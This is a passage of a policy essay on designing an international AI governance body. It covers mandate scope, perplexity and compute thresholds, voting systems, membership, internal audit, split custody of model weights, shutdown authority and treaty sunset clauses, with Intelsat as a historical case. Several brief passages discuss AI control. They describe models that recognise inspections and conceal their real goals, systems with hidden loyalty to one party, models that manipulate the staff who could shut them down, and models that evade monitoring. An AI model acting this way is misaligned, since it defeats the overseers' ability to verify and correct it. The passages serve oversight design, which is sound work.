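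Standard-setting can lock in a definition or a test. The body can revise its standard, but by then companies may have built products around the old version and legislatures may have copied it into law. Governments can still depart from a bad standard with some difficulty, so the damage is usually reversible. Ho and colleagues expect international standard-setting to be slow, and suggest that a small group of leading AI states could deal with urgent risks first. They warn that such a group might find it harder to recruit other countries later, which would be joining a system that its founders had designed for themselves.

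Enforcement is harder to undo because it penalises states that leave. States already bar flights from countries that lack ICAO certification, and they could similarly refuse to import AI from countries that an AI body had not certified. A government might then follow a rule it knew was outdated, because breaking it alone would lose the country foreign customers. Members could still agree to drop the penalty together, and any member could expel the inspectors unless AI systems enforced the rules.

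Joint development is probably the hardest function to reverse, partly because members may have closed their own programmes. Joint safety research is less dangerous, especially if its researchers can test models without holding the weights. But a safety project can grow into a development project, because it would need large amounts of computing power, skilled engineers and access to the best models, which is most of what a developer needs. A mandate should therefore state what the body must not do as well as what it may do.

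The body can reverse some forms of benefit-sharing more easily than others. It can stop paying for training courses or cut off online access to a model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already copied. Ho and colleagues consider offering access to advanced AI as a reward for accepting safety rules. This could persuade more states to join, but it would also tie safety regulation to benefit-sharing. If the shared systems later turned out to be dangerous, withdrawing them would remove many members' reason for obeying the rules.

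### Purpose, geography and capacity

*Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) reduces the design of an AI institution to three choices, which are purpose, geography and capacity. The purpose may be to coordinate, analyse, develop or investigate, or to do several of these. Geography covers who belongs to the institution and how far its jurisdiction extends, and capacity covers its staff and infrastructure. Stix argues that the first institutions are especially important because governments will deal with later AI through them. In an unexpected crisis, it is often quicker to use an existing organisation than to create one.

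Coordination seems the safest purpose, since a coordinator mainly helps its members work together. Stix compares part of this role to a "quasi back office". But a coordinator still influences which efforts succeed, because projects that do not fit the common position lose support, and members with more resources can set that position more easily. Even a body with no formal power can therefore entrench an approach that suits only some countries. Drawing members from more regions would bring in more points of view, but they would take longer to reach a shared understanding before anyone acts.

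Limiting a body's computing power could constrain it more reliably than the wording of its purpose. Lawyers can stretch a phrase such as "supporting safe development" to cover building a frontier model, but an agency with only enough computing power to run tests could not train one. Founders who want a body to remain a regulator could cap the computing power it may own or rent. The cap would have to leave enough to test the most capable systems, and those tests may come to need more computing power.

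### A narrow mandate that grows by modules

Founders could begin with one or two functions and add others later as separate modules, each with its own text and ratification. A first agreement might cover only verifying large training runs. Members might add a module on emergencies three years later and another on access to AI after that. As with separate treaties, a state could accept some modules and refuse others. The people who wrote each new module would also know more about AI than the founders did.

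This approach suits AI because the right scope is hard to define in advance. Billions of people use AI, and most of what they do with it needs no international supervision. Ho and colleagues recommend concentrating on advanced systems that pose significant global risks, but note that frontier models are outdated and widely available a year later. They cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a dangerous system that costs $1 billion to train when the body opens would cost $10 million four years later, and a body designed to monitor five companies might have to monitor hundreds.

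Modules can be easy to add and hard to remove. Suppose the body has 60 members and needs a two-thirds vote to add or remove a module. Forty states can add one, and any 21 can then keep it, even if the other 39 have come to think it harmful. If a simple majority could remove a module, 31 votes would be enough. Removal by simple majority would suit a restriction on research better than a ban on a weapon, because states may disarm only if they trust the ban to last.

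Critics of a narrow mandate can reply that a body without power locks in inaction, because states that find its weakness convenient could refuse every further module. Similarly, states banned biological weapons by treaty, but their negotiations on a system to verify the ban failed. Bostrom and colleagues' criteria also support this reply. Conditional stabilisation requires that somebody can act before a catastrophe, and a module that takes five years to negotiate may arrive too late.

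This is a strong argument against a weak mandate, but a narrow mandate need not be weak. A body could have the power to inspect any large data centre and halt a training run, but no authority over anything else. Its founders could also start with the function that would be hardest to add later. Governments often prefer to begin with the least controversial function, which makes the first meeting easier but postpones the hardest negotiation to a time when some states may have a large lead in AI.

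Governments could also agree on emergency powers in advance and leave them dormant. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a convention that would begin when AI crossed defined capability thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties on the intelligence explosion. Forethought is unsure whether the enforcement and technical details would work. A month is also very little time to negotiate such treaties, so governments would need to prepare drafts beforehand.

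### Restricting only the most dangerous capabilities

A mandate can also restrict only some capabilities. MacAskill argues that an international AI project should limit only the most dangerous ones, chiefly the ability to do AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. Other proposals for such a project generally require all frontier development to take place inside it. According to Forethought, MacAskill's approach could improve society's ability to handle risk, weaken the incentive to race, and make companies more willing to cooperate.

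The approach would also reduce the harm from a mistake in the mandate. Restricting automated AI research could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, which would give members more time to correct other mistakes. If the restriction turned out to be unnecessary, people would still have had the benefits of AI in medicine and most other fields.

MacAskill is uncertain whether this is technically feasible. There is good reason for doubt, because a system that can write software, do mathematics and plan experiments already has many of an AI researcher's skills. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in the company's post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that surprising new capabilities mostly emerge from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Nobody knew in advance which capabilities would appear when. If Pachocki is right,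 developers cannot simply leave out one dangerous skill.

Other evidence is more encouraging. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that this stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A body might therefore forbid training on AI research tasks, although a model could still pick up much of the skill from ordinary programming. It could also restrict what developers do with a model that is good at research.

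A restriction on activities needs a definition that companies cannot evade. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) is about limits on the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that slows progress substantially, works even when companies relabel their activities, and is simple enough for experts to agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three tests, but it would restrict safety research. They exclude some kinds of work for this reason, but they would rather restrict a harmless activity than miss one that speeds up AI progress. An international body would probably have to accept the same compromise.

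### How a measure written into a mandate can age

Any mandate that covers only dangerous AI has to say how to identify it. Many rules use the number of operations performed in training. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25, and MacAskill's draft treaty has a computing threshold too. Operations are easy to count, but such a threshold can soon become outdated, as the one in the imaginary charter with 40 founders did. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many of them with far fewer, according to a report on Kaplan's reply by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A treaty that applied only above 10^26 would have missed most of a leading developer's new models.

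Pachocki proposed perplexity as a better measure. To calculate it, developers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it assigns to each correct next token (a word or part of a word). The log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens, and the perplexity is *e* raised to that average. Lower scores mean better predictions. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.1 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

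Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman consider perplexity the most promising basis for these thresholds, provided developers also use other evaluations.

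Adjustable limits are less likely than a fixed number to lock in a mistake. But Pachocki had not set a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted. Nor had he specified the monitoring milestone or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Developers also use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI reported its scores on internal code that a rival or an international inspector would need permission to use.

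Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity alone would make a poor limit. He first objected that it ignores improvements from reinforcement learning. IT之家 reported that he compared several OpenAI models' log-perplexity with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. The last two columns of the table below add hypothetical limits of 0.89 for log-perplexity and 145 for the index.

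| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index | Below 0.89? | Above 145? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | no | no |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | no | no |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | no | yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | yes | no |

The perplexity limit would stop GPT-4.5 but allow o3, the more capable model. A rule that applied when a model crossed either limit would stop both models, while a rule that applied only when a model crossed both limits would stop neither. Treaty drafters who choose several measures must therefore decide how to combine them. A body also could not rely on this index, because the index belongs to one of the companies the body would regulate.

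Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure by changing their training methods so that the perplexity score got worse while the model remained just as capable. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

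A measure can also lose its value for a time and then recover it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in between came from later stages of training. Perplexity then began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. A body that had chosen perplexity in 2023 would have seen almost no progress for most of that time, and might have dropped the measure shortly before it became useful again.

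Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He suggests that outside auditors work inside the companies, and that developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. Some of these measurements are closer to the danger than perplexity is, but they require more judgement. They may also become less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

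Founders could put the body's aim in the charter and its measures in a technical annex that members can revise quickly. The charter might prohibit anyone from letting AI improve itself without human oversight, which Kaplan and Pachocki both want to prevent, while the annex would list the current tests and thresholds. Members could replace an outdated test without renegotiating the whole treaty. But whoever controlled the annex would decide which systems the treaty covered, so the rules for revising the annex would need as much care as the rules for amending the charter.

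## Choosing members, voting rules and checks on power

Founders who agree on a mandate still have to decide who will apply it and who can change it. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal offered a way to organise these choices in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001). They assume that states design institutions deliberately to serve their own interests, so different problems lead to different designs. They compare institutions along five dimensions:

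- *Membership*: who belongs. The G7 admits only rich countries, while the UN is open to nearly every state.
- *Scope*: which issues the institution covers.
- *Centralisation*: whether one body carries out tasks such as collecting information, settling disputes or enforcing rules.
- *Control*: how members take decisions, especially how they vote.
- *Flexibility*: how the rules cope with new circumstances. An escape clause lets a member set aside a rule for a time, while a renegotiation clause can change the whole institution.

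Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal offer 16 conjectures about which problems lead to which designs. Several concern uncertainty, and governments negotiating over AI face all three kinds that the paper describes. A government may not know what its rivals want, what they are doing in secret, or how the technology will develop.

When states doubt one another's intentions, they should restrict membership, because applicants show they are serious by meeting a demanding entry requirement. NATO, for example, expects candidates to have a firmly established democracy and civilian control of the army. An AI body could make applicants open their largest data centres to inspectors before they get a vote. When states cannot observe one another's behaviour, they should collect information centrally, which is an argument for a shared inspectorate.

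The less governments know about AI, the more reason they have to want flexible rules, but also to want the power to block decisions, including rule changes, that might turn out badly for them.

An escape clause can ease this conflict by letting a worried state exempt itself instead of blocking the rule for everyone. That might work for a rule about sharing benefits, but not for a limit on dangerous training runs, where one exempt state could endanger the rest. Koremenos and colleagues also expect flexibility to fall as membership grows, because renegotiation becomes harder. They note that commodity agreements with about forty parties come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the G7.

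The conjectures are predictions about what self-interested states will choose. A design that suits its founders could still be bad for everyone else.

### Who can pass a decision and who can block it

A low voting threshold makes decisions easy, but states that expect to lose may refuse to join. Requiring unanimity reassures those states but slows decisions. Rose Hadshar of Forethought describes this trade-off in *Lit review of some international organisations* (rosehadshar, 2026), a rough survey that took about 20 hours and drew partly on conversations with language models. In the decades after the Second World War, about 45 per cent of intergovernmental organisations used majority voting, 35 per cent required unanimity and 20 per cent gave members different numbers of votes.

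The table compares five systems. The EU Council is the body in which ministers from the European Union's member governments vote.

| System | Example | Needed to pass | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | UN General Assembly, ordinary decisions | 97 of 193 states, if all vote | Any 97 states |
| Population weighting | EU Council, population test | States with 65 per cent of the EU's people | States with more than 35 per cent, if there are at least four of them |
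| Financial weighting | International Monetary Fund (IMF), changes to members' quotas | 85 per cent of the votes | The United States alone |
| A veto for every member | NATO | All 32 states | Any one state |
| Double majority | IMF, amendments to its founding agreement | Three fifths of the 191 members, with 85 per cent of the votes | The United States alone, or the 77 smallest members |

Under *one state, one vote*, a country's size does not affect its voting power. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Powerful states can accept this because most Assembly resolutions do not bind them, but they would be less willing to accept it in a body that could halt their companies' training runs. rosehadshar tentatively suggests that the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, failed to attract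 the United States because its members would not accept weighted voting.

*Population weighting* would shift power towards the largest countries. India and China together have about 35 per cent of the world's people, so they could block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. The United States, with about 4 per cent, would probably never agree to such a system. The EU makes population weighting acceptable by combining it with a count of states. Most measures must meet a population threshold and also have the support of 55 per cent of members, currently 15 of 27. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the EU's people, but they cannot block a measure on population grounds without a fourth state.

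*Financial weighting* suits the countries that pay. An IMF member's votes depend mainly on its quota, which partly reflects the size of its economy and also determines its contribution. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) lists every member's share. When a proposal needs 85 per cent of the votes, members with more than 15 per cent can block it. The United States has 16.49 per cent and is the only country that can do so alone. No two other countries can do so together. Japan and China, the next largest, have 12.22 per cent between them, though adding Germany would bring them to 17.53 per cent. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have 14.15 per cent, so they fall just short, but they could block a proposal if Saudi Arabia joined them.

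The United States can use its veto at the International Monetary Fund to keep that veto. It would lose the veto if its share of the votes fell by about one and a half percentage points, but a change in quotas needs 85 per cent of the votes and therefore American consent. The United States is in a similar position at the World Bank's main lending arm, where it has 16.05 per cent of the votes, according to the World Bank's *United States* page, and where amendments also need 85 per cent.

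A *double majority* gives small members some protection too. An IMF amendment needs acceptance from three fifths of the members as well as 85 per cent of the voting power, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. On Petróczy's figures, the 77 smallest members have less than 4 per cent of the votes, but they could block an amendment if they all refused it. A double majority makes it harder for one group to exploit another, but it also creates a second way to block reform.

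A reform may also stall after winning the vote. In December 2023, IMF governors with 92.86 per cent of the votes supported a 50 per cent increase in quotas (IMF, 2023), but members then had to consent individually. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent of quotas had done so, which was still too few (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ*, 2025). The IMF later moved the deadline to 15 November 2026 (Yaregal, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*, 2026). The increase was delayed even though it would leave voting shares unchanged and preserve the American veto, as the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* explains.

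### Why a share of the votes is not a share of the power

In the early years of the European Economic Community, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each in its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could not change any result, because it would matter only if the other countries supplied exactly 11 votes, and they couldn't since each had an even number.

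The Banzhaf index measures this kind of influence by counting the possible coalitions in which a member is critical, meaning that the coalition would win with that member and lose without it. A member's index is its count divided by the sum of all members' counts. Luxembourg was not critical in any coalition, so its index was zero.

Petróczy calculated an index of voting power for the IMF. When a decision needs half the votes, the United States has 23.26 per cent of the power, well above its 16.49 per cent of the votes. When a decision needs 85 per cent, the United States, Japan, China and Germany each have 2.91 per cent of the power. Very few coalitions reach that threshold, and those that do usually have so few votes to spare that they would fail if any large member left. Members' shares of power match their shares of the votes most closely at a threshold of 58 or 60 per cent, depending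 on the measure. Even at 58 per cent, only about a quarter of all possible coalitions could pass a decision.

The index treats every coalition as equally likely, although governments vote with their allies. It also gives the United States and Japan the same score when a decision requires 85 per cent of the votes, even though only the United States can block such a decision alone. Drafters of an AI charter should therefore calculate how often each member would be decisive and which members could stop a reform alone. They can often correct an imbalance by changing the threshold, which may be easier than renegotiating each member's share of the votes.

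### Fixed votes and growing populations

Voting shares that start out fair can become unfair. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6 per cent in 2000 to 17.7 per cent in 2024, but it has only about 6 per cent of IMF votes. *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that China's frustration over this is widely credited as one reason it created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. China has 26.4 per cent of the votes there, more than any other member. Members that cannot get their shares updated may eventually take their money and attention elsewhere.

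An automatic formula would prevent this problem but could create a worse one after AGI. MacAskill and Hadshar argue in their Forethought note that countries in a joint AGI project should have fixed votes, because populations could grow extremely fast after AGI. A country might create digital citizens, or use artificial wombs to gestate children and robots to raise them. If votes depended on population, the country whose population grew fastest could take control.

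Suppose votes are allocated by population, and two members have 100 million people each and so half the votes each. If one of them creates 900 million digital citizens, it will have 1,000 million of the 1,100 million citizens and 91 per cent of the votes. Allocating votes by economic output would be no safer, since a member with better AI might multiply its output just as quickly.

MacAskill and Hadshar also want the fixed votes to reflect the members' sizes. Equal votes for each country would give people in small countries far more power than Americans, and the United States would be less likely to accept that arrangement. But they admit that weights proportionate at the start could become very disproportionate later. In the example, if the digital citizens had moral claims equal to humans', each citizen of the larger country would have a tenth of the voting power of a citizen of the other.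 Fixed votes would stop a country from taking over by deliberately growing its population, but they might also deny most of the population a fair say.

Members could compromise by limiting how quickly voting shares can change. If no country's share could rise by more than one percentage point a year, a member with 30 per cent of the votes would need 21 years to reach 51 per cent. That would give the other members time to decide whether its new citizens were a fair reason for more votes or a way to seize power. But the limit would also make a real injustice slower to correct, and members would have to agree in advance on who counts as a citizen.

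### A coalition of democracies or a wider membership

MacAskill and Hadshar prefer that a coalition of democracies, rather than all countries, govern an AGI project. Their least controversial reason is feasibility. A global democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and pressing for one might lead the United States to build AGI alone.

They also think wider membership would add fairly little moral diversity. Replacing one ruler with a system that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. This comparison assumes that each additional person adds less than the one before. Someone who cared about how many people had a say could reply that expanding from 800 million to 8 billion would include another 7.2 billion people.

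Their most controversial reason is that global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project. Survey answers are weak evidence of how governments would vote on an AI board, but the gap is large. Even the lower figure is still worrying. A coalition of democracies would need a way to suspend a member that stopped being democratic, and that member should not be able to veto its own suspension.

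One argument for wide membership is that it makes an institution more legitimate. The Congressional Research Service notes that developing countries may be less willing to follow the advice of international financial institutions that they think the West dominates. But adding members may not help. rosehadshar cites a survey in which people who work at international organisations saw regional bodies as more legitimate than global ones. They also saw more legitimacy in bodies that let non-state groups take part and that reach decisions through real discussion.

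China is the hardest case. A regulator that excluded China could not inspect Chinese data centres, so it would miss many of the systems it was meant to oversee. China might also put more effort into an organisation of its own, as it did with the infrastructure bank. Opponents of admitting China can point to its conduct inside existing institutions. According to the Congressional Research Service, Chinese officials have reportedly pressed World Bank staff to improve China's rating in an important publication and blocked a report on its state-owned companies. Limiting China's votes would not prevent such pressure, although strong protection for staff might.

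Which states should be members depends on what the institution does. A regulator needs to include every state where companies train the most capable systems, even if some are authoritarian. There are much better reasons to be selective about who joins a joint AGI project, because its members would control the technology itself.

Either way, many countries would have to live with rules that others wrote. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) point out that African countries mostly use frontier AI rather than build it, and have little representation where governments discuss its rules. They warn of growing dependence on infrastructure and institutions designed elsewhere. But a seat alone would not be enough. Iluobe and Selvan assessed AI strategies from 13 African countries and the African Union, and found that all 14 strongly emphasised development. They rated attention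 to safety as high in only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, and low in six. The strategies contain little about the concentration of power, which may matter most to countries outside a joint project. Smaller delegations would need their own technical staff to make good use of a vote.

Koremenos and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to control in a small group, but that a larger membership allows more trade-offs when members disagree over who gains. AI raises both problems, which makes this dispute hard to settle. Koremenos and colleagues suggest using membership to solve one problem and the scope of the agreement to solve the other. For example, a small group could enforce the safety rules while a wider agreement gave other countries access to AI and a share of the profits. MacAskill and Hadshar similarly want outsiders to receive major benefits and credible promises that the project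 will respect their sovereignty.

Countries that receive benefits but have no vote depend on the members' continued goodwill, so the founders could also give them a narrow legal power, such as a right to block rules that would apply on their territory. The founders should make it possible for these countries to join later. The WTO requires a two-thirds vote to admit a new member, while ITER, the international fusion project, requires unanimity. A unanimity rule would let one founder keep out a rival indefinitely.

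### Independent audit and separate risk monitoring

Votes are of little use if the people who run the body can hide what it does. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes several internal checks for a project run by the US government, and an international body could adapt many of them.

The first is an audit team that would check whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work. It is modeled on the American inspector general, an official inside a government agency who can examine records and demand information. In an international body, the auditors should report directly to all the members, because a director who saw their reports first could suppress them. The auditors would still be vulnerable to capture. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, so many auditors would come from the companies whose methods they examined, and might hope to work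 there again.

Deadlock over appointments could also leave the auditors without a leader. Some American posts at international financial institutions have gone more than a decade without a presidential appointee, according to the Congressional Research Service. A charter could let an independent panel appoint the auditors' leader if members failed to agree within three months.

A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe before each major step, such as training a model or using it inside the project, but would have no say over whether to go ahead. People who make that decision have to weigh risks against benefits, and the wish to proceed can distort their view of the risk. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council on hazards such as dangerous chemicals also called for a clear distinction between assessing risks and managing them. But it did not recommend entirely separate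 staff, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. *Safety Features* favours full separation, with weekly meetings to share information, because the stakes are so high.

Setting up such a team requires no new technology, but its estimates would rest on unproven methods. Experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. The team might use AI systems to improve its forecasts, but then it would be relying on the systems it was supposed to assess. Its managers could also choose people who always produced reassuringly low estimates.

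Staff also need a safe way to object. *Safety Features* recommends a process like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel reviews a technical disagreement. The objector could remain anonymous and speak through a representative. This would be especially useful in an international body, where employees might fear both the director and their home government.

### Shared control of weights, shutdown and loyalty

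Some checks would limit what the body's leaders can physically do. Members could divide custody of the model weights by encrypting them and splitting the key among themselves, using a well-established method called secret sharing. To let any two of five governments recover the key, a cryptographer draws a straight line whose height at zero is the key and gives each government a different point on the line. Any two governments can combine their points to reconstruct the line and find the key, but a single point reveals nothing about it. Replacing the line with a curve that has more bends can raise the number of governments needed to three or four.

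The number of governments that must cooperate to unlock the weights affects the risks of both capture and deadlock. If the threshold is three of the five, any three could conspire to take the weights or refuse to release them. If it is four, a conspiracy is harder to organise, but two governments are enough to block access. Dividing the key is mathematically sound, but it protects only stored weights. To run the model, somebody has to decrypt the weights on the chips, and whoever controls the building might copy them. Nobody has shown that secure hardware can reliably prevent a government with unlimited physical access from doing this. A member might also have kept a copy of the weights from before the key was divided.

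Shared shutdown authority would let several parties stop dangerous work. *Safety Features* proposes that any member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. One designated person would carry out the order and have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Restarting would need a supermajority of the board. An international body could likewise let a minority of its members order a brief pause.

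This arrangement makes stopping easy and restarting hard, which is sensible when a mistake might be irreversible. But if a board of 12 needs a two-thirds vote to restart, any five members could keep the project closed, perhaps to let a rival project catch up. Requiring them to give technical reasons, and letting the risk team publish a reply, would make this abuse more obvious but wouldn't prevent it.

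Remote shutdown also conflicts with security. *Safety Features* proposes protecting the data centres from attack by disconnecting them from outside networks, which rules out a remote off switch. Foreign members would have to trust somebody on site or station their own staff there. Controls built into the chips might eventually help, but they still need research and testing. A member with physical control of the chips would also have a strong incentive to disable those controls.

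*Rules against loyal AI* address the worst failure, in which the systems obey one person or state regardless of what the members decide. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that a private company's AGI might by default follow its chief executive, who could then ignore the board. A director or host government could try to gain similar control over an international project's AI. The charter could forbid anyone from training a system to favour one member, and require the systems to refuse orders that bypass the agreed procedure. Several governments could examine the training data and instructions, and no official could change them alone.

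Members would still need to know whether the finished system complied. *Safety Features* notes that a model may recognise a test and conceal its real goals, so good behaviour during an inspection is weak evidence of compliance. No current method can rule out a carefully hidden loyalty. The members who controlled the approved procedure could also openly use it to make the systems serve them alone. Founders could reduce that risk by requiring a larger majority to change the systems' loyalties than to make ordinary decisions. But the majority should not be so large that one member could block the correction of a mistake in the original instructions.

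## Setting time limits, review and exit rules

Voting rules determine who can change an international body. Time limits, reviews and exit rules determine when members have to consider changing it, and what happens if they cannot agree. Founders have six main tools:

| Tool | How it works | If members cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset or reauthorisation clause | A rule or body expires on a set date unless members renew it | The rule or body ends |
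| Interim agreement | Members start on temporary terms and promise to negotiate lasting ones | The temporary terms continue or lapse, depending on the text |
| Scheduled review | Members meet at set intervals to assess the agreement | The agreement continues unchanged |
| Amendment by supermajority | A large majority, such as two thirds, can change the rules | The agreement continues unchanged |
| Escape clause | One member can set aside a rule for a time, sometimes only with the others' approval | The member can still use the clause, unless it needs approval |
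| Withdrawal clause | One member can leave after giving notice | The member leaves anyway |

The last column matters most, because states often fail to agree. Under a scheduled review or an ordinary amendment rule, states that like the existing terms can keep them by refusing every proposal. Under a sunset clause, they also need enough votes to renew the institution when it expires. In a body of 60 members that decides by a two-thirds vote, any 21 members can block a change during the body's term, but any 21 can also close the body on the expiry date by refusing to renew it.

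### How often treaties use these tools

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos compiled a dataset of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, drawn at random from the UN's treaty collection. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) reports that more than half had a fixed duration. Over 80 per cent of the economic agreements had an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of Koremenos's book on the dataset. A later chapter, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), reports that 70 per cent of the agreements had a withdrawal clause and 19 per cent had an escape clause. Only 13 of the 234 had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no limit on their duration.

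A permanent charter with no exit would therefore be unusual. But the dataset gives minor agreements the same weight as major treaties, so it is only a rough guide to what states would accept in a global AI body. If founders include no clause on ending or leaving the treaty, international law presumes that it lasts indefinitely and that its members have no right to withdraw.

The main reason to give an agreement an end date is uncertainty about the future. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, for example, each exporting country had a quota that also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted shares that could change. Koremenos argues that a permanent agreement would have made this dispute impossible to settle. With a limited term, both sides could accept the first quotas and bargain again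 later. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

An end date can also shorten negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that states took twice as long to negotiate agreements without an end date. Part of the difference may be because states choose permanent treaties for harder subjects. Still, governments have less reason to fight over terms they can soon reopen, which would help if a crisis left them little time to found an AI body.

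One trial period may be enough if states mainly need to learn from experience how an agreement will divide the gains. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) models this case. AI probably doesn't fit it, because each generation of systems could change who gains. That favours a series of fixed terms over a single trial followed by a permanent charter.

### Intelsat's interim agreement

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought proposes as a model for an AGI project, began under an interim agreement. President Kennedy announced plans for a global satellite system in May 1961, and in 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build it with other countries. The United States had the technology and money to build it alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing a system would have served that aim badly. According to Forethought,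 European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

The Europeans accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate, and governments signed the interim agreement in August 1964. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave each member a share of the votes equal to its share of the costs, so the United States started with 61.0 per cent. As new members joined, everyone's share would shrink in proportion, but the newcomers' combined original shares could not exceed 17 per cent.

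Forethought gives slightly different figures, with an opening US share of 60.1 per cent and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent. These are inconsistent, because 83 per cent of 60.1 is 49.9, which is less than a majority. The treaty's figure of 61.0 per cent does leave a majority, since 83 per cent of it is 50.6. But the treaty contains no explicit minimum, and the US share could have fallen further if the United States had declined to pay its part of any extra costs and other members had paid instead.

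The United States could win any ordinary vote alone, provided that members with another 8.5 votes attended the meeting. But 14 important matters, including budgets, large contracts and the price of satellite time, needed its votes plus at least 12.5 from other members. The European members together had 30.5 votes, while Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5. A united Europe could block decisions on those 14 matters at first, because the other three could not supply 12.5 votes.

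On some of these matters, Europe could block a decision for up to 60 days. After that, the United States needed only 8.5 extra votes to settle the type of satellite for the first global system, or the budgets, contracts and launches for the early satellites. Canada, Australia and Japan together had just enough votes to provide them. Europe kept its power to block decisions on the other matters. These rules kept construction moving while giving the allies influence over decisions that could wait.

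The agreement also set a timetable for replacing itself. A committee of members had to recommend lasting arrangements by 1 January 1969, in a report that represented the full range of opinion. The United States then had three months to call a conference. The new arrangements had to protect members' investments and give every member a chance to influence general policy. Members hoped to have them in force by 1 January 1970.

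Talks began in February 1969 and took more than two years. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, and a working group turned it into a draft. Members agreed on the text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, after two thirds of them had signed. The new agreement capped the United States at 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the system. It also ended Comsat's management of the system, after a transition period that lasted until 1979, and made it easier for regions to set up their own satellites.

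By then, Intelsat had achieved its first goal. It launched a satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. It later faced competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and became a private company in 2001. Neither its founding terms nor its near-monopoly became permanent.

### If the leader grows stronger

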